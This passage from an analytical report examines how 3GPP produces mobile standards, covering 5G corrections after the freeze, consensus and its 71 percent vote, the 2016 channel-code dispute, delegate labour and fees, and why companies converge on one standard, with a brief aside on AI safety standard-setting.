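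The restriction protects equipment already in use. At the June 2026 meeting, the group urged caution in changing frozen releases because commercial networks depend on them. Even a correction that improves the text can cause trouble if some manufacturers adopt it and others don't.

### The early 5G specifications

3GPP had planned to complete the first 5G specifications in June 2018, but many operators and manufacturers wanted to launch earlier. So in March 2017, 3GPP agreed to finish one part by the end of that year and that part's message definitions by March 2018.

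This part became known as non-standalone 5G, because it relied on the existing 4G core network. Standalone 5G, with its own core network, followed in September 2018. The last of these instalments, which engineers call "drops", came in 2019 and added further ways to combine 4G and 5G equipment.

By late 2018, the first networks were about to open and 3GPP was still correcting the specifications. Companies wanted to know whether equipment they had already designed would work with the corrected versions. *Interoperability and compatibility of 5G specifications* (2018), by the leaders of 3GPP's radio groups, addresses this question by distinguishing two kinds of correction.

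Some corrections change the message definitions in a way that is incompatible with the old version. A phone without the update may then be unable to read the whole message and may lose its connection, even if the correction concerns a feature that no operator has switched on. Engineers can often avoid this by adding new information in a way that older phones can ignore, although the result is less tidy. The group leaders said the December 2018 version would contain no incompatible changes to the message definitions of the main protocol for controlling the radio connection.

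Other corrections change how a function behaves. In some cases, the function will not work until both the phone and the network have the correction. The problem usually affects only that function, so it matters little if early phones don't use the function. 3GPP did not classify these corrections as compatible or incompatible, and the assurance about the December version did not cover them. Even with no incompatible message changes coming, a company could still have to update its products to make a particular function work.

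The same article describes the September 2018 version as broadly the basis for the first 5G networks worldwide. 3GPP had frozen the non-standalone part in March, so the text that companies relied on came six months after the freeze. The group leaders worked for companies such as Nokia, Qualcomm and Ericsson, which had products to sell, so they had good reason to sound reassuring. But commercial 5G began in 2019, according to *Migration Matters*, so the corrections did not prevent an early launch.

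The larger drawback may have been in the design. Ericsson now describes the non-standalone start as a mistake, because it held back features that need a 5G core network. 3GPP also standardised five ways of moving from 4G to 5G, but operators have deployed only two commercially, according to a paper on 6G migration from RCR Wireless. Ericsson sells core networks and would have gained from earlier demand for them, and operators that wanted faster service quickly may view the decision more favourably. Still, the early specifications met an immediate need partly by putting off a harder change.

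#### One drop for 6G

3GPP agreed to deliver the first 6G specifications in a single drop, with one final freeze of the machine-readable definitions no earlier than March 2029, according to *6G Timeline*, a web page that reproduces the agreement. StreamingMeme's *3GPP sets March 2029 for first 6G standards code freeze* (2026), which summarizes a Light Reading report, attributes the choice to problems with past multi-phase development. 3GPP has also made a standalone system its starting point for 6G, but it had not settled the question of migration from 5G by June 2026.

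The words "no earlier than" are notable because 3GPP is normally concerned about finishing late. They make it harder for members to ask for part of 6G ahead of the rest, as they did with 5G. Operators seem to be in less of a hurry this time. NGMN (2026), an alliance of mobile operators, stresses that robust standards need enough time and expects commercial 6G in the early 2030s. Ericsson expects the first systems in 2030.

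In 5G, the non-standalone part could go ahead while other parts were late. 6G is planned as a single drop, so a serious delay in any essential part could hold up everything, unless 3GPP cuts that part back or abandons the single drop.

### Whether a finished release is ready to build from

Manufacturers can usually build from a release that ends on time, provided they expect to revise their products. According to the 3GPP working methods, companies implement the specifications almost in parallel with the writing, which is why 3GPP needs strict and fast procedures for changes.

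This arrangement favours companies that take part in the meetings. The radio group leaders observed in 2018 that manufacturers involved in 3GPP had quite likely understood an unclear passage as its writers intended, and might already have built their products that way. A company that had only the published text would have had to guess the meaning or wait for the correction.

The corrections count less heavily against 3GPP's speed because more careful drafting would not have prevented all of them. It would probably have prevented some, especially when 3GPP met a date with unfinished work, as it did with Release 17. But companies find other errors only when they build and test products. Critical Comms' *3GPP freezes Release 19 and progress begins on 6G* (2026) gives implementation and testing as the sources of the corrections still allowed in that release. A longer drafting period would not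 find all of these errors, and it would delay the products that reveal them.

The corrections affect 3GPP's lead times more than the intervals between its releases. If every release needed another six months before companies could rely on it, as the non-standalone part of 5G did, the 6G radio link would take about 51 months from the start of its study instead of 45. Six months is only a rough guide because it comes from a single, unusually rushed case. A release's official end date is the earliest reasonable estimate of when it is ready, and the first release of a new generation may well need longer.

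## What consensus means in 3GPP

3GPP's members settle almost everything without voting. When they can't agree, they can vote, and a proposal passes with 71 percent of the votes cast. A company that objects can delay a decision and often wins changes to it, but it can't block one indefinitely alone.

### Agreement without a vote

3GPP defines consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition, reached through a process that tries to take all views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments. Farrell and Simcoe (2009), in *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization*, quote ISO's definition, which has almost the same wording, so the definition doesn't explain any difference in pace between the two bodies.

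Chairs may have to judge whether opposition is sustained, whether the issue is substantial and whether the opponents are an important part of the group. Usually they don't need to, because members revise and resubmit a proposal until the objections stop, which can take many rounds. According to 3GPP's *TSG Working Agreements*, members still could not agree in November 2023 on the seventh revision of a change request about traffic from phones to the network.

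Chairs can ask for a show of hands to see where members stand. When a group decides by email, it treats silence as agreement. *Two ways of deciding*, from What the Spec, counts 97,521 documents in 3GPP's records that ended as "approved" and 16,137 that ended as "not pursued". 3GPP adopted the latter label because some groups found "rejected" unacceptable.

A member can also object without blocking a decision. At the June 2026 plenary of the services and architecture group, members assigned a working group a naming task despite an objection. The Spec's *What it did, and what the record will not say* notes that the meeting report records the objection next to the decision but doesn't include a vote count or list who agreed. At an in-person meeting, only members in the room can object or vote, not those following online.

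### Working agreements and the 71 percent rule

If a clear majority favours one approach and a small minority keeps opposing it, the chair can declare a working agreement. The group then carries on as if it had reached consensus. 3GPP publishes the working agreement online, and opponents can challenge it until seven days before the meeting that would vote on it. That meeting is normally the next one of the working group or its parent group, whichever comes first.

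The working agreement stands unless somebody challenges it, in which case the members vote. If less than 71 percent vote in favour, the group must undo every change it made under the agreement and go back to looking for consensus.

The process can take less than three weeks. On 23 August 2024, the chair of the architecture working group declared a working agreement on saving energy in 5G networks. Opponents challenged it, and members confirmed it by vote on 12 September.

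Suppose a group has 100 members with voting rights, of whom 20 don't vote and 10 abstain. Abstentions don't count, so a proposal needs 50 of the remaining 70 votes to reach the required 71 percent. If it gets 50, it passes with the support of only half the group. If one supporter switches sides, it has 49 votes, or 70 percent, and fails. In most votes at least 30 percent of members with voting rights must take part, but 3GPP dropped this requirement for working agreements in 2020.

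The rule lets a group overrule a small minority, but it is less useful when the group has to choose between two popular proposals. The chair must turn the choice into two yes-or-no questions and decide which to ask first. If 42 of the 70 voters want option A and 28 want option B, A gets 60 percent and fails. B then fails too, unless at least 22 of A's supporters decide they would rather have B than nothing.

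### Limits on large companies and on chairs

Each membership has one vote, and a multinational can hold several memberships. In February 2024, 3GPP capped the votes of companies under common ownership at 16 in any ballot, with no more than 8 through any one Organizational Partner. The cap is loose, because a company with 16 votes would need only five more to reach the 21 that were enough to block a proposal in the example above. If members cast 55 votes or fewer, it could block the proposal alone.

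A member company normally earns a vote at the second in-person meeting it attends and loses it after missing three in a row. This rule makes it harder to pack a single meeting with newcomers, but favours companies that can afford to keep sending people. At in-person meetings, a member can also carry proxy votes for up to five others.

Chairs have considerable influence, because they judge whether there is consensus, declare working agreements and choose the order of questions. Members elect them for two years, by secret ballot if more than one candidate stands. A chair can serve a third consecutive term only if nobody else comes forward by a deadline. If 30 percent of a group's members request it, the group must vote on dismissing its chair, and dismissal again requires 71 percent.

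Each working group has a chair and up to two vice chairs. Since February 2025, no more than two of these leaders can come from companies with the same home partner, such as ETSI or CCSA. After four years with two leaders from one partner, the group must go four years with at most one. 3GPP waives these limits when no other candidate is available.

A member who disagrees with a chair's ruling on a vote can appeal to the Project Co-ordination Group, but the ruling stands in the meantime, so an appeal doesn't by itself stop the work. Members must exhaust 3GPP's own appeals before going to court.

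### How often members vote

3GPP lists 60 working agreements between August 2011 and August 2024, an average of fewer than five a year. The list includes only those that a meeting report explicitly documents, so there may have been others.

| What happened to the working agreement | Number |
|---|---|
| Nobody challenged it | 37 |
| Opponents withdrew their objection or challenge | 7 |
| Members reached a compromise | 7 |
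| Members confirmed it by vote | 4 |
| Members overturned it by vote | 5 |

Two of the four confirmed entries have the same text, so members seem to have voted on eight separate disputes and overturned the majority's choice in five.

Groups can also vote without declaring a working agreement first. 3GPP's *Elections and Technical Votes* lists 17 ballots on technical questions from March 2021 to May 2025, about four a year. Nearly all the other ballots it lists were elections. None of the 17 took place in the radio groups. The two records differ slightly, since three of the 17 concerned working agreements that the other list gives as withdrawn or settled by compromise.

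Some disputes in the radio groups come close to a vote. In early 2026, one group declared a working agreement on how much spectrum 6G devices could use in the band around 7 GHz, and opponents challenged it. Ofinno, a wireless research company, reports that the March plenary reached a compromise and avoided a formal vote.

### Whether a rarely used vote saves time

The possibility of a vote probably discourages some companies from holding out. A chair declares a working agreement only when opponents have refused to give way, yet in 37 of 60 cases nobody challenged it. In 2019, for example, twelve companies supported removing an unfinished function from Release 16 and two opposed it. The group moved the function to Release 17, and the two companies did not challenge the decision. They may have expected to lose a vote or found the later release acceptable.

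A vote can also end a long argument. In early 2012, members had long argued over a limit on radio emissions, the only issue still blocking approval of a new frequency band. The chair declared a working agreement on 9 February, and the next plenary confirmed it by vote.

But the majority can't count on winning. In March 2019, only two companies sustained their objection to a set of changes to the 5G radio, yet the changes failed to get 71 percent at the next plenary. Other members evidently had doubts that they had not pressed. The five defeats give chairs a reason to keep looking for a compromise, but they don't mean that most unchallenged working agreements would also have failed, because opponents are more likely to challenge when they expect to win.

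Voting is unlikely to be the main reason for 3GPP's steadier schedule since 2008. 3GPP was already clarifying its rules on voting rights in October 2006, during the 30-month gap between Releases 6 and 7. It added working agreements to its procedures in May 2009, but the pace had already improved by then, with Release 8 finished that March, only a year after Release 7. Groups may have used working agreements informally before they were added to the procedures.

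#### Consensus as a waiting contest

In a 2012 paper in the *RAND Journal of Economics*, Farrell and Simcoe show why a way of breaking deadlocks could save time. In their model, two companies each sponsor a proposal and know the quality of only their own. They can't compromise or pay each other, so each waits for the other to concede, even though delay hurts both. The company with the better proposal waits longer because it gains more from winning, so the better proposal wins.

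The length of the wait depends on how much a company cares whose proposal wins. In the model, this vested interest is *v* = (*W* − *L*)/*L*, where *W* is the winner's share of the standard's value and *L* is the loser's. When *v* is close to zero, the companies agree almost at once.

Suppose quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. In the model, a company with a proposal of quality *q* then concedes once delay has reduced the standard's present value to (1 − *q*²)^*v* of the original. If *q* is 0.5 and the winner gets twice as much as the loser, *v* is 1, and the company holds out until a quarter of the value is gone. At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, that takes almost three years. If the winner gets only 20 percent more than the loser, the company concedes after about seven months.

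A neutral party can improve on this by stopping the contest at the right moment, even if it then picks a winner at random. The contest lasts longest when both proposals are good, and choosing the wrong one then does the least harm. In the example where the winner gets twice as much, the best time to step in is after about 14 months. Farrell and Simcoe suggest that a hard deadline could stop the contest, as could neutral members who hold the deciding votes under a supermajority rule.

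3GPP has deadlines and a supermajority rule, but the model fits it only partly. Members with the deciding votes may have their own commercial interests, and members do compromise, which the model rules out. In 2014, one group averaged all the companies' proposed figures, then averaged that with the second-least strict figure, and nobody challenged the result.

### How the IETF and ISO decide

The IETF, which writes internet protocols, doesn't vote. The chair of a working group decides whether it has reached "rough consensus", which implies support from well over 51 percent of active participants, according to *Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe, 2010). *What the Spec* explains that the chair should judge whether the group has answered the objections, rather than count people. One person can therefore hold up a document with an unanswered objection, but twenty people can't do so merely by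 disliking it. Chairs sometimes ask participants to hum for or against a proposal, because a show of hands looks too much like a vote. A steering group then invites comments from the whole IETF and reviews the result.

A persistent objector probably has more power in the IETF than in 3GPP. Farrell and Simcoe quote a 2004 IETF document that admits the organisation had no way to deal effectively with someone who blocks progress and still protect people with a genuine concern.

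ISO, by contrast, makes a vote part of its normal process. Under the 2004 rules that Farrell and Simcoe cite, a draft international standard needs approval from two-thirds of the participating national bodies, and the committee must try to resolve negative votes. This threshold is lower than 3GPP's, but a supermajority vote alone doesn't make a standards body fast. ISO's usual timetable for a standard is no shorter than the time 3GPP spends on a feature. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which shares these rules with ISO, reported an average development time of 87 months in 1991. By 1999, it was finishing a fifth of its standards in under three years.

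#### Commercial stakes and delay

Simcoe's 2012 paper in the *American Economic Review* examines why the IETF slowed down as the internet became a business. It covers 2,601 drafts that groups received between 1993 and 2003 and revised at least once.

The IETF publishes some documents as standards and others as information or experiments that it doesn't endorse. Both types go through the same publication process, often in the same working group, but companies have much less reason to fight over a document without an endorsement. Simcoe therefore used the unendorsed documents to estimate ordinary delays, such as those caused by a slow chair or a difficult technology, and checked whether the standards took longer.

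The paper measures commercial stakes by the share of company and network-provider email domains on a group's mailing list in the year before a draft appeared, which it calls the "suit-to-beard" ratio. Each additional percentage point was associated with 7.8 more days of work on a standard. Private-sector participation rose by about 30 points during the 1990s, which implies 234 extra days, or nearly eight months. The average standard took 774 days from first draft to final revision.

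The comparison could mislead if authors gave up on contentious standards and published them as unendorsed documents. To check for this, Simcoe also counted formal requirement words, such as "must" and "shall", in the first draft as a sign of what the authors originally intended. The findings are still correlations from one organisation, but they fit the waiting-contest model well. The IETF used rough consensus throughout the period but still slowed down, which suggests that what participants stand to gain or lose can matter more than the decision rule.

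### The dispute over 5G channel codes

In 2016, 3GPP's members disagreed about which channel codes 5G should use. A channel code adds extra bits to a message so that the receiver can correct errors. Each type of code needs its own circuits and involves different patents, so companies had strong reasons to prefer one over another.

There were three main proposals for carrying users' data:

- Nokia, Qualcomm, Samsung, Intel and many others wanted low-density parity-check (LDPC) codes.
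- Huawei and several operators wanted polar codes, a newer type that the Turkish professor Erdal Arikan invented in 2009.
- Ericsson, LG and Orange wanted to keep the turbo codes of 4G and add LDPC for the highest speeds.

The Chinese firms ZTE, Xiaomi and Oppo backed LDPC, while the European operators Vodafone and Deutsche Telekom backed polar codes. The camps were therefore more mixed than the contest between Western and Chinese firms described in *Huawei Has Billions Riding on Claim to Be 5G Patents Powerhouse* (Morris, 2019).

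In August, the working group scheduled the choice of data code for its October meeting in Lisbon, according to AccelerComm and others' *Observations on channel codes for NR eMBB data* (2016). At that meeting, a coalition that included Ericsson, Orange and LG argued against polar codes. AccelerComm and others' *WF on channel codes for NR eMBB data* (2016) warned of "significant risk" because no commercial product yet used polar codes, and raised concerns about flexible LDPC.

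Members reached the final deal in Reno late one November evening. According to a participant who commented on the blog 3G4G (2016), they chose LDPC codes for data and polar codes for the control channel, which carries instructions such as when a phone may transmit. *The Politics of 5G Standardization* (2016), by Signals Research, an analyst firm that attended, calls the outcome "an agreement of sorts".

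3GPP's list of working agreements has no entry for this dispute, although it skips one number from around that time. A vote would probably not have helped. In August, about two dozen companies backed LDPC and about 15 backed one of the alternatives. If each had cast one vote, LDPC would have received a little over 60 percent.

The result had good technical reasons behind it. Control messages are short, and polar codes can perform well on short messages, while LDPC suits large amounts of data at high speed. 4G had also used different codes for data and control. In February 2026, the radio group was using both LDPC and polar codes as the starting point for its 6G study, according to 3GPP's *FL summary#1 for 6G channel coding* (2026). Reusing familiar designs is convenient and benefits companies with patents on them, but members would have had less reason to keep polar codes if the codes had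 worked badly.

The deal also divided the gains between rival camps. Morris calls it a massive win for Huawei, which had built up many patents on polar codes, and quotes an insider who described it as a "Solomon-like decision". Another anonymous source told Morris of an unwritten understanding that no company may dominate a 3GPP standard. These remarks are weak evidence on their own, but they fit a late-night deal that gave each of the two strongest camps a channel. The drawback is that 5G phones have to support both codes.

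The members could compromise because there were two channels, and each could use a different code. Had they needed a single code for both, the dispute might have looked more like the waiting contest in Farrell and Simcoe's model. They would still have been under pressure to settle as the 5G deadlines approached, but neither side could have won under the 71 percent rule.

### Consensus backed by a vote

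3GPP works by consensus backed by a supermajority vote, so its record is evidence about that kind of consensus. Members can outvote one or two determined companies within weeks, but they have to bargain when opponents cast 30 percent or more of the votes. They settled the channel-code dispute by bargaining, so 3GPP's record is also partly due to its members' willingness to make deals.

The argument's first premise, that 3GPP decides by consensus, still holds, because consensus doesn't require unanimity and 3GPP rarely votes on technical questions. But 3GPP's speed isn't evidence that an organisation could move quickly if it gave each participant a permanent veto, since that is a different rule.

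## The staff and money behind the pace

3GPP's pace depends on a large amount of skilled labour, and companies pay for most of it. Between 2005 and 2014, delegates spent about 3.45 million hours in working group meetings, or roughly 1,900 person-years of full-time work. With so many people, 3GPP can run many projects at once. Sending more delegates would probably not finish any one project much sooner, because each group has limited time to discuss it.

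### Ten years of meetings

Baron and colleagues calculated the hours from the attendance lists of 825 working group meetings. They also collected 301,316 contributions from 2005 to 2013. Both the lists and the contributions came from 3GPP's public archive. Each working group keeps records differently, and together the groups had described what happened to contributions in 28,084 ways, which the researchers sorted into six categories.

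The data for the final years look incomplete. Recorded hours fell by two-thirds between 2013 and 2014, and the researchers think late reporting may explain part of the earlier fall in 2012 and 2013. The contribution records leave out a technical group that was responsible for 2G at the time.

Two of the three authors, Gupta and Roberts, worked for Qualcomm, which owns many patents on mobile technology. Their paper uses the size of 3GPP's standards to answer complaints that 3G involves too many standard-essential patents, which anyone implementing the standard must use. Gupta and Roberts therefore had a reason to stress how much work the standards take, but the underlying documents are public, so other researchers can check the counts.

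The figure of 1,900 person-years is based on a working year of 1,800 hours. The busiest year, 2011, accounts for about 250 person-years. Baron and colleagues assumed that everyone on an attendance list stayed eight hours every day of the meeting, although some people leave early and others negotiate late into the evening.

The count also leaves out the quarterly plenaries, travel and all the work between meetings, when engineers write contributions and read those from other companies. If each hour in a meeting required two more outside it, the ten-year total would be about 5,750 person-years. An organisation that wanted to write AI safety standards on 3GPP's timetable would first have to find enough qualified people.

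3GPP's meeting schedule has become busier in the last few years. It counted 20,323 registrations for 124 meetings in 2024 and 27,000 for 176 in 2025. Membership was 856 in December 2025, hardly changed since 2023, so the growth probably came from existing members sending people more often. In August 2025, over 1,500 experts gathered in Bengaluru for the radio groups' meetings. Five eight-hour days for that many people come to 33 person-years of work.

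Registrations overstate attendance, since one person registers many times a year and some registrants never turn up. For the June 2026 plenary of the services and architecture group, 568 people registered but only 365 checked in, according to What the Spec's *The meeting and its shape*. IEEE ComSoc reported over 590 delegates across all of that month's plenaries.

### A few companies write most of the documents

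Nine companies submitted 60 percent of the contributions that Baron and colleagues collected. Of the 492 firms that attended meetings, 161 submitted none. The later count by Casaccia and colleagues shows a similar concentration from 2016 onward.

The concentration varies between groups. The ten most active firms wrote 79 percent of the contributions in one group that specifies core network protocols, but 47 percent in the group that sets service requirements. This may be because describing what a service should do takes less specialised knowledge than writing a protocol.

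Support for new work items was similarly concentrated, with ten companies accounting for 58 percent of the supporters' names on proposals. The rules require only four supporters, but the average proposal had nearly ten, so the leading companies usually sought allies.

These counts are a poor measure of a company's influence or the value of its ideas. The table shows what happened to the contributions in the dataset.

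| Outcome | Share of contributions |
|---|---|
| Approved | 27% |
| Sent back for revision | 24% |
| Noted, without a decision | 21% |
| Not treated, usually for lack of time | 15% |
| Rejected or withdrawn | 7% |
| No outcome recorded | 6% |

A proposal that its author revises three times counts as four contributions. The total also includes routine paperwork. 3GPP's *Tdoc List* (2026), one working group's list from February 2026, begins with the meeting's agenda and the previous meeting's report, each numbered like a technical proposal.

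Many documents also repeat one another. In 6GWorld's *6G in Dalian*, an attendee at the May 2026 meetings complained that twenty companies had presented nearly the same idea and that the groups had merely noted thousands of documents. A delegate who finds the compromise that ends a dispute, on the other hand, may not have written any of the documents.

Baron and colleagues conclude from the 27 percent approval rate that fewer than a third of proposals enter the standard. That estimate is probably too low, because groups later accepted revised versions of many documents that had been sent back. Groups approved nearly four documents for every one rejected or withdrawn.

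### Who pays

Members pay their own delegates' wages and travel because their sales and patent income depend on the result. The chairs, who judge whether the industry has reached consensus, normally need their employers to approve the time and resources the job takes. All 18 people whom 3GPP listed as chairs in December 2025 worked for companies, three of them for Samsung.

In-person meetings carry a separate fee. In 2025 it ranges from €900 a year for up to three attendances to €221,700 for 901 to 1,000 (ETSI, 2025). One delegate at one meeting counts as one attendance. A small company that sends an engineer to six meetings pays €3,000, or €500 per attendance, while a company with 700 attendances pays €109,350, or about €156 per attendance.

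Companies spend far more on wages than on these fees. Attendances in Baron and colleagues' data lasted 37 hours on average, so 700 of them would take about 14 person-years. The larger company's fee would come to about €7,600 per person-year, a small fraction of an engineer's salary. For the small company, six meetings would take about an eighth of one engineer's working year, not counting preparation.

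Some meetings also have a host. Keysight, a test equipment maker, hosted the June 2026 plenaries in Singapore, and India's standards body and telecommunications department supported the Bengaluru meetings.

ETSI provides most of the permanent support staff, who form a team called the Mobile Competence Centre. 3GPP's *Mobile Competence Centre* lists about 16 officers who look after the technical groups, usually one per group. Other partners also contribute staff, such as the officer for one radio group, who came on secondment from CCSA, the Chinese partner.

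A separate team of around 20 experts from various partners writes test specifications. The support team also provides continuity, because the officer who coordinates each release's content and calendar has been on it since 1999.

### Whether more people would make 3GPP faster

Baron and colleagues' yearly figures allow a rough comparison between staffing and speed. The table stops at 2012 because the later data look incomplete.

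| Year | Hours in meetings | Contributions | Release that ended | Months since previous release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 247,000 | 14,000 | 6 | 36 |
| 2006 | 330,000 | 24,000 | – | – |
| 2007 | 378,000 | 33,000 | – | – |
| 2008 | 390,000 | 46,000 | 7 | 30 |
| 2009 | 429,000 | 51,000 | 8 | 12 |
| 2010 | 451,000 | 46,000 | 9 | 12 |
| 2011 | 453,000 | 41,000 | 10 | 15 |
| 2012 | 375,000 | 37,000 | – | – |

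Between 2005 and 2010, meeting hours rose by more than 80 percent, and 3GPP went from a release every two or three years to one every year. The extra people may have helped speed up the releases, but 4G could explain both changes, because it gave companies reason to send more engineers and to finish quickly.

Later experience suggests that adding staff does not necessarily speed up releases. The hours for 2011 imply about 12,000 attendances, compared with 27,000 registrations in 2025. The 2025 figure also includes plenaries and people who registered but did not attend, but attendance has probably not fallen. Yet Release 19 took 18 months, longer than Releases 8, 9 or 10. Releases may have grown since then, in which case the additional staff produced more work but did not finish it sooner.

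#### Meeting time as the limit

Extra delegates can add documents without adding time to discuss them, because only one person in a room can speak at a time. Attendance hours don't reflect this limit, since one hour with 200 people in the room counts as 200 hours. From 2005 to 2009, contributions rose by a factor of 3.6, while attendance hours rose by a factor of only 1.7.

The working group for system architecture budgets its meeting time in units. Its chair wrote in 3GPP's newsletter in June 2025 that each meeting has 36 units, from 12 sessions in each of three parallel streams. The nine meetings planned for Release 20 gave the group 324 units. It set aside less than half of them (156) for new work, 91 for maintaining earlier releases and 77 as a reserve.

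Anyone proposing a project for the group has to estimate how many units it needs, and the parent group may cut the project's scope. A fourth stream would create more units, but sending more delegates would not. With a fourth stream, each company that wanted to follow everything would need another person in the room, and the group would have more separate discussions to keep consistent.

Groups never treated 15 percent of contributions, or 44,610 documents over the nine years, which is another sign of overload. The work that went into them wasn't necessarily wasted, because a group may have discussed the same idea in another company's document.

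Groups also save time by having a moderator condense the documents. In August 2025, when the working group responsible for the radio signal first discussed its 6G study, members submitted 55 contributions to one agenda item. NTT DOCOMO's *FL summary#1 on overview of 6GR air interface* (2025) combined them into one paper for discussion.

#### Problems with the working methods

In June 2025, 3GPP approved a study of how it writes and maintains specifications. According to 3G4G's *3GPP Study on Modernization of Specification Format and Procedures for 6G (6GSM)* (2026), the study examines whether the current tools and processes are still suitable as 6G approaches. Members write their changes in Microsoft Word. Samsung's *pCR 21.802* (2025) reports that the support team had been discussing the problems with using Word for over ten years.

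Nokia et al.'s *Pseudo-CR on Shortcomings, Pain Points and Potential Improvements to 3GPP Specification Format* (2025), a proposal from eight large companies, lists 15 problems, some of which directly delay the work. After each plenary, an editor must merge the approved changes into the specifications by hand, and in some groups a single support officer does all the merging. The new text sometimes appears only shortly before the deadline for the next working group meeting. Engineers then either start their next changes late or base them on an old version.

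Editors who merge changes by hand can also accidentally delete text when several changes affect the same section. Some specifications are so long that they crash the software or take minutes to open. Delegates who edit a shared document at the same time can end up with conflicting copies.

The eight companies considered asking delegates to do the merging, but judged that this would only shift the work to other people. ETSI was having a tool developed to merge changes automatically, but the companies did not know whether delegates would be able to use it. The study's first draft (3GPP, 2025) has a section on the benefits of the current tools, and the eight companies note that a Word file conveniently keeps all of a specification's content together.

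More delegates would make the merging problem worse, since they would propose more changes. More support staff or better software could shorten the wait between a decision and the updated text. But the companies did not estimate how much time the problems waste, and 3GPP has kept up its pace since 2008 despite them. Faster updates would probably save a few weeks in each quarterly cycle, which would help engineers prepare but would not by itself bring a release date forward.

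### Who is missing

ETSI (2025) told the European Commission that four European organisations, representing consumers, environmental groups, trade unions and small businesses, are full members with voting rights for €2,100 a year. ETSI membership also makes them eligible to join 3GPP, but the low fee does not make participation affordable, because they would still need to pay engineers who could follow the work.

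One engineer could not follow all of 3GPP's work. For the last week of August 2025, 3GPP scheduled its five radio working groups in Bengaluru and nine other groups in Gothenburg. Even the architecture group has three parallel streams, which one person can't attend at once. Under 3GPP's attendance rules, an organisation could keep its vote in a group that meets six times a year by going to every third meeting, but it would then miss most of the discussions in which members revise proposals and settle differences.

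3GPP's members also came from only 41 countries in June 2025, although people use mobile phones almost everywhere. In 2014, more than half of the members had their headquarters in the United States, France, the United Kingdom, Germany or Japan, but that share may have changed since.

Users without a product to sell can take part if somebody pays for their representative. The First Responder Network Authority, a US government body, employs Lipford as a standards engineer to support public safety users. An intergovernmental organisation for marine navigation aids became a Market Representation Partner in November 2025, after working with 3GPP since 2018. Both institutions had their own budgets and a specific use for mobile networks. Consumers worried about a general harm, such as excessive phone use, have no obvious equivalent institution to represent them.

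Without consumer or environmental representatives, 3GPP can probably agree more quickly, because fewer people raise objections that engineers can't resolve by changing a design. An organisation that paid for these representatives to attend would learn about more problems before it published a standard, but would take longer to make some decisions.

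## Why mobile companies want a common standard

Mobile companies agree on common standards because a system that nobody else supports is worth very little. They still disagree about which technology to adopt, since the choice affects who collects patent royalties and who has to redesign products.

### Two companies choosing one technology

Economists describe this situation as a game in which companies X and Y each choose technology A or technology B. In each cell below, the first number is what X earns and the second is what Y earns.

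| | Y adopts A | Y adopts B |
|---|---|---|
| X adopts A | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| X adopts B | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Two companies may prefer different technologies, but each would rather adopt the other's than be the only one using its own. Once both have adopted the same one, neither gains by switching. Farrell and Simcoe (2011) use a game of this kind in *Four Paths to Compatibility* to explain why companies that all want compatibility may still fight over its form. A company can benefit more from its own technology being chosen because it holds patents, has a head start in development or already has products in use.

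If the companies had to choose without talking, they could easily pick different technologies. In the game's mixed equilibrium, each picks its own favourite 60 percent of the time, so they match only 48 percent of the time. Each then expects to earn 1.2, less than the 2 it would get if both used the other company's favourite. A committee helps by letting them agree on one technology before they build anything.

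But a company can also hold out during negotiations. Suppose each year of delay reduces the value of an agreement by 10 percent. X can concede now and earn 2. If it waits a year, it earns 2.7 if Y concedes and 1.8 if X has to concede anyway. Waiting is the better choice if X thinks there is more than a 22 percent chance that Y will give in. Y can reason the same way, so both may wait even though they know delay hurts them.

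The companies would agree almost at once if the winner earned little more than the loser, as in the waiting contest that Farrell and Simcoe model. The winner could also secure quick agreement by paying the loser half a point, leaving each with 2.5 and no reason to wait. In Simcoe's model of standards committees, some delay is useful because proposals improve over time. Negotiations last too long only when companies have conflicting interests and lose something by conceding. Standards bodies are reluctant to allow cash payments, often because of antitrust law, so companies usually offer technical compromises or better licensing terms.

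A common standard also depends on the zeros in the table. If each company could instead earn 2.5 with its own technology, neither would accept 2 for adopting the other's. Several forces keep the value of going alone low for mobile companies.

### Why going alone pays so little

#### Phones, networks and scale

A phone is useless without a compatible network, and a network brings in no revenue without phones. Phone makers and network equipment makers therefore need to agree on how their products communicate by radio.

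This explains why each network needs a standard, but not why the whole world needs the same one. Networks can pass calls to each other even if their radio links differ, and the industry operated with different systems for years. In 1999, for example, GSM had 89 percent of mobile subscribers in Europe but 4 percent in North America, where several other systems were in use (Selian, *From 2G to 3G*, 2001).

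Economies of scale give companies a stronger reason to agree on a worldwide standard. If a chip costs $500 million to design, that adds $50 to the cost of each phone when a manufacturer sells 10 million phones and $5 when it sells 100 million. Selian argues that economies of scale helped create GSM, because equipment sales for a single national system could not pay for research, production and distribution. Twenty-six European phone companies committed to a single system.

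MetroPCS, an American operator, left the CDMA family of standards for LTE, the 4G radio technology that 3GPP first specified in Release 8. Its technology chief told Capacity Media's publication *LTE* that global support was a key factor in the decision and that CDMA lacked global economies of scale.

#### Operators as buyers

Network operators buy so much equipment that manufacturers can't easily ignore their preferences. Polsterer, in a presentation for T-Mobile, explained that operators commit to a network technology for decades and have to decide while engineers are still writing the standard. A common standard gives operators some protection, because they can switch suppliers if one raises its prices or falls behind.

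Operators also gain if their customers can use other networks when they travel. In late 2007, Verizon Wireless, which used CDMA, chose LTE partly so that its customers could roam on the networks of Vodafone, its part-owner, according to Fortune's *The battle over next generation cellular networks* (2007). In a trade show speech in April 2008, Vodafone's chief executive asked the whole industry to support LTE, according to the blog post *Qualcomm on 4G sidelines* (2008).

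Operators also acted together when the NGMN alliance, whose founders included China Mobile, NTT DoCoMo, Vodafone, Orange, KPN and T-Mobile, endorsed LTE. Sprint, another founder, was planning to use the rival technology WiMAX and left in protest. It told Microwave Journal that the group was supposed to stay neutral between technologies (*Sprint looks increasingly isolated as it quits NGMN Alliance*).

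In the game, buyers like these can end the waiting. If the largest customers announce that they will buy only A, Company Y has little reason to hold out for B. Operators are more neutral than manufacturers, since they usually care more about price and coverage than about whose patents the standard uses, though each still prefers a standard that works with the network it already owns.

#### Spectrum licences

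Mobile operators need government licences to use most of their radio frequencies. Governments can widen the market for a phone by setting aside the same frequencies in many countries. Hjelm reports that in 1992 an ITU conference identified frequencies around 2 GHz for 3G worldwide. In 1998, ETSI chose its 3G radio technologies to fit particular parts of that range.

Licences also give operators a reason to hurry. An operator that has paid for new frequencies earns nothing from them until it can buy equipment that uses them, and Selian described the fees for 3G licences as exorbitant. This pressure probably doesn't explain 3GPP's regular releases, though, because each country issues licences on its own schedule.

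### The ITU's deadlines

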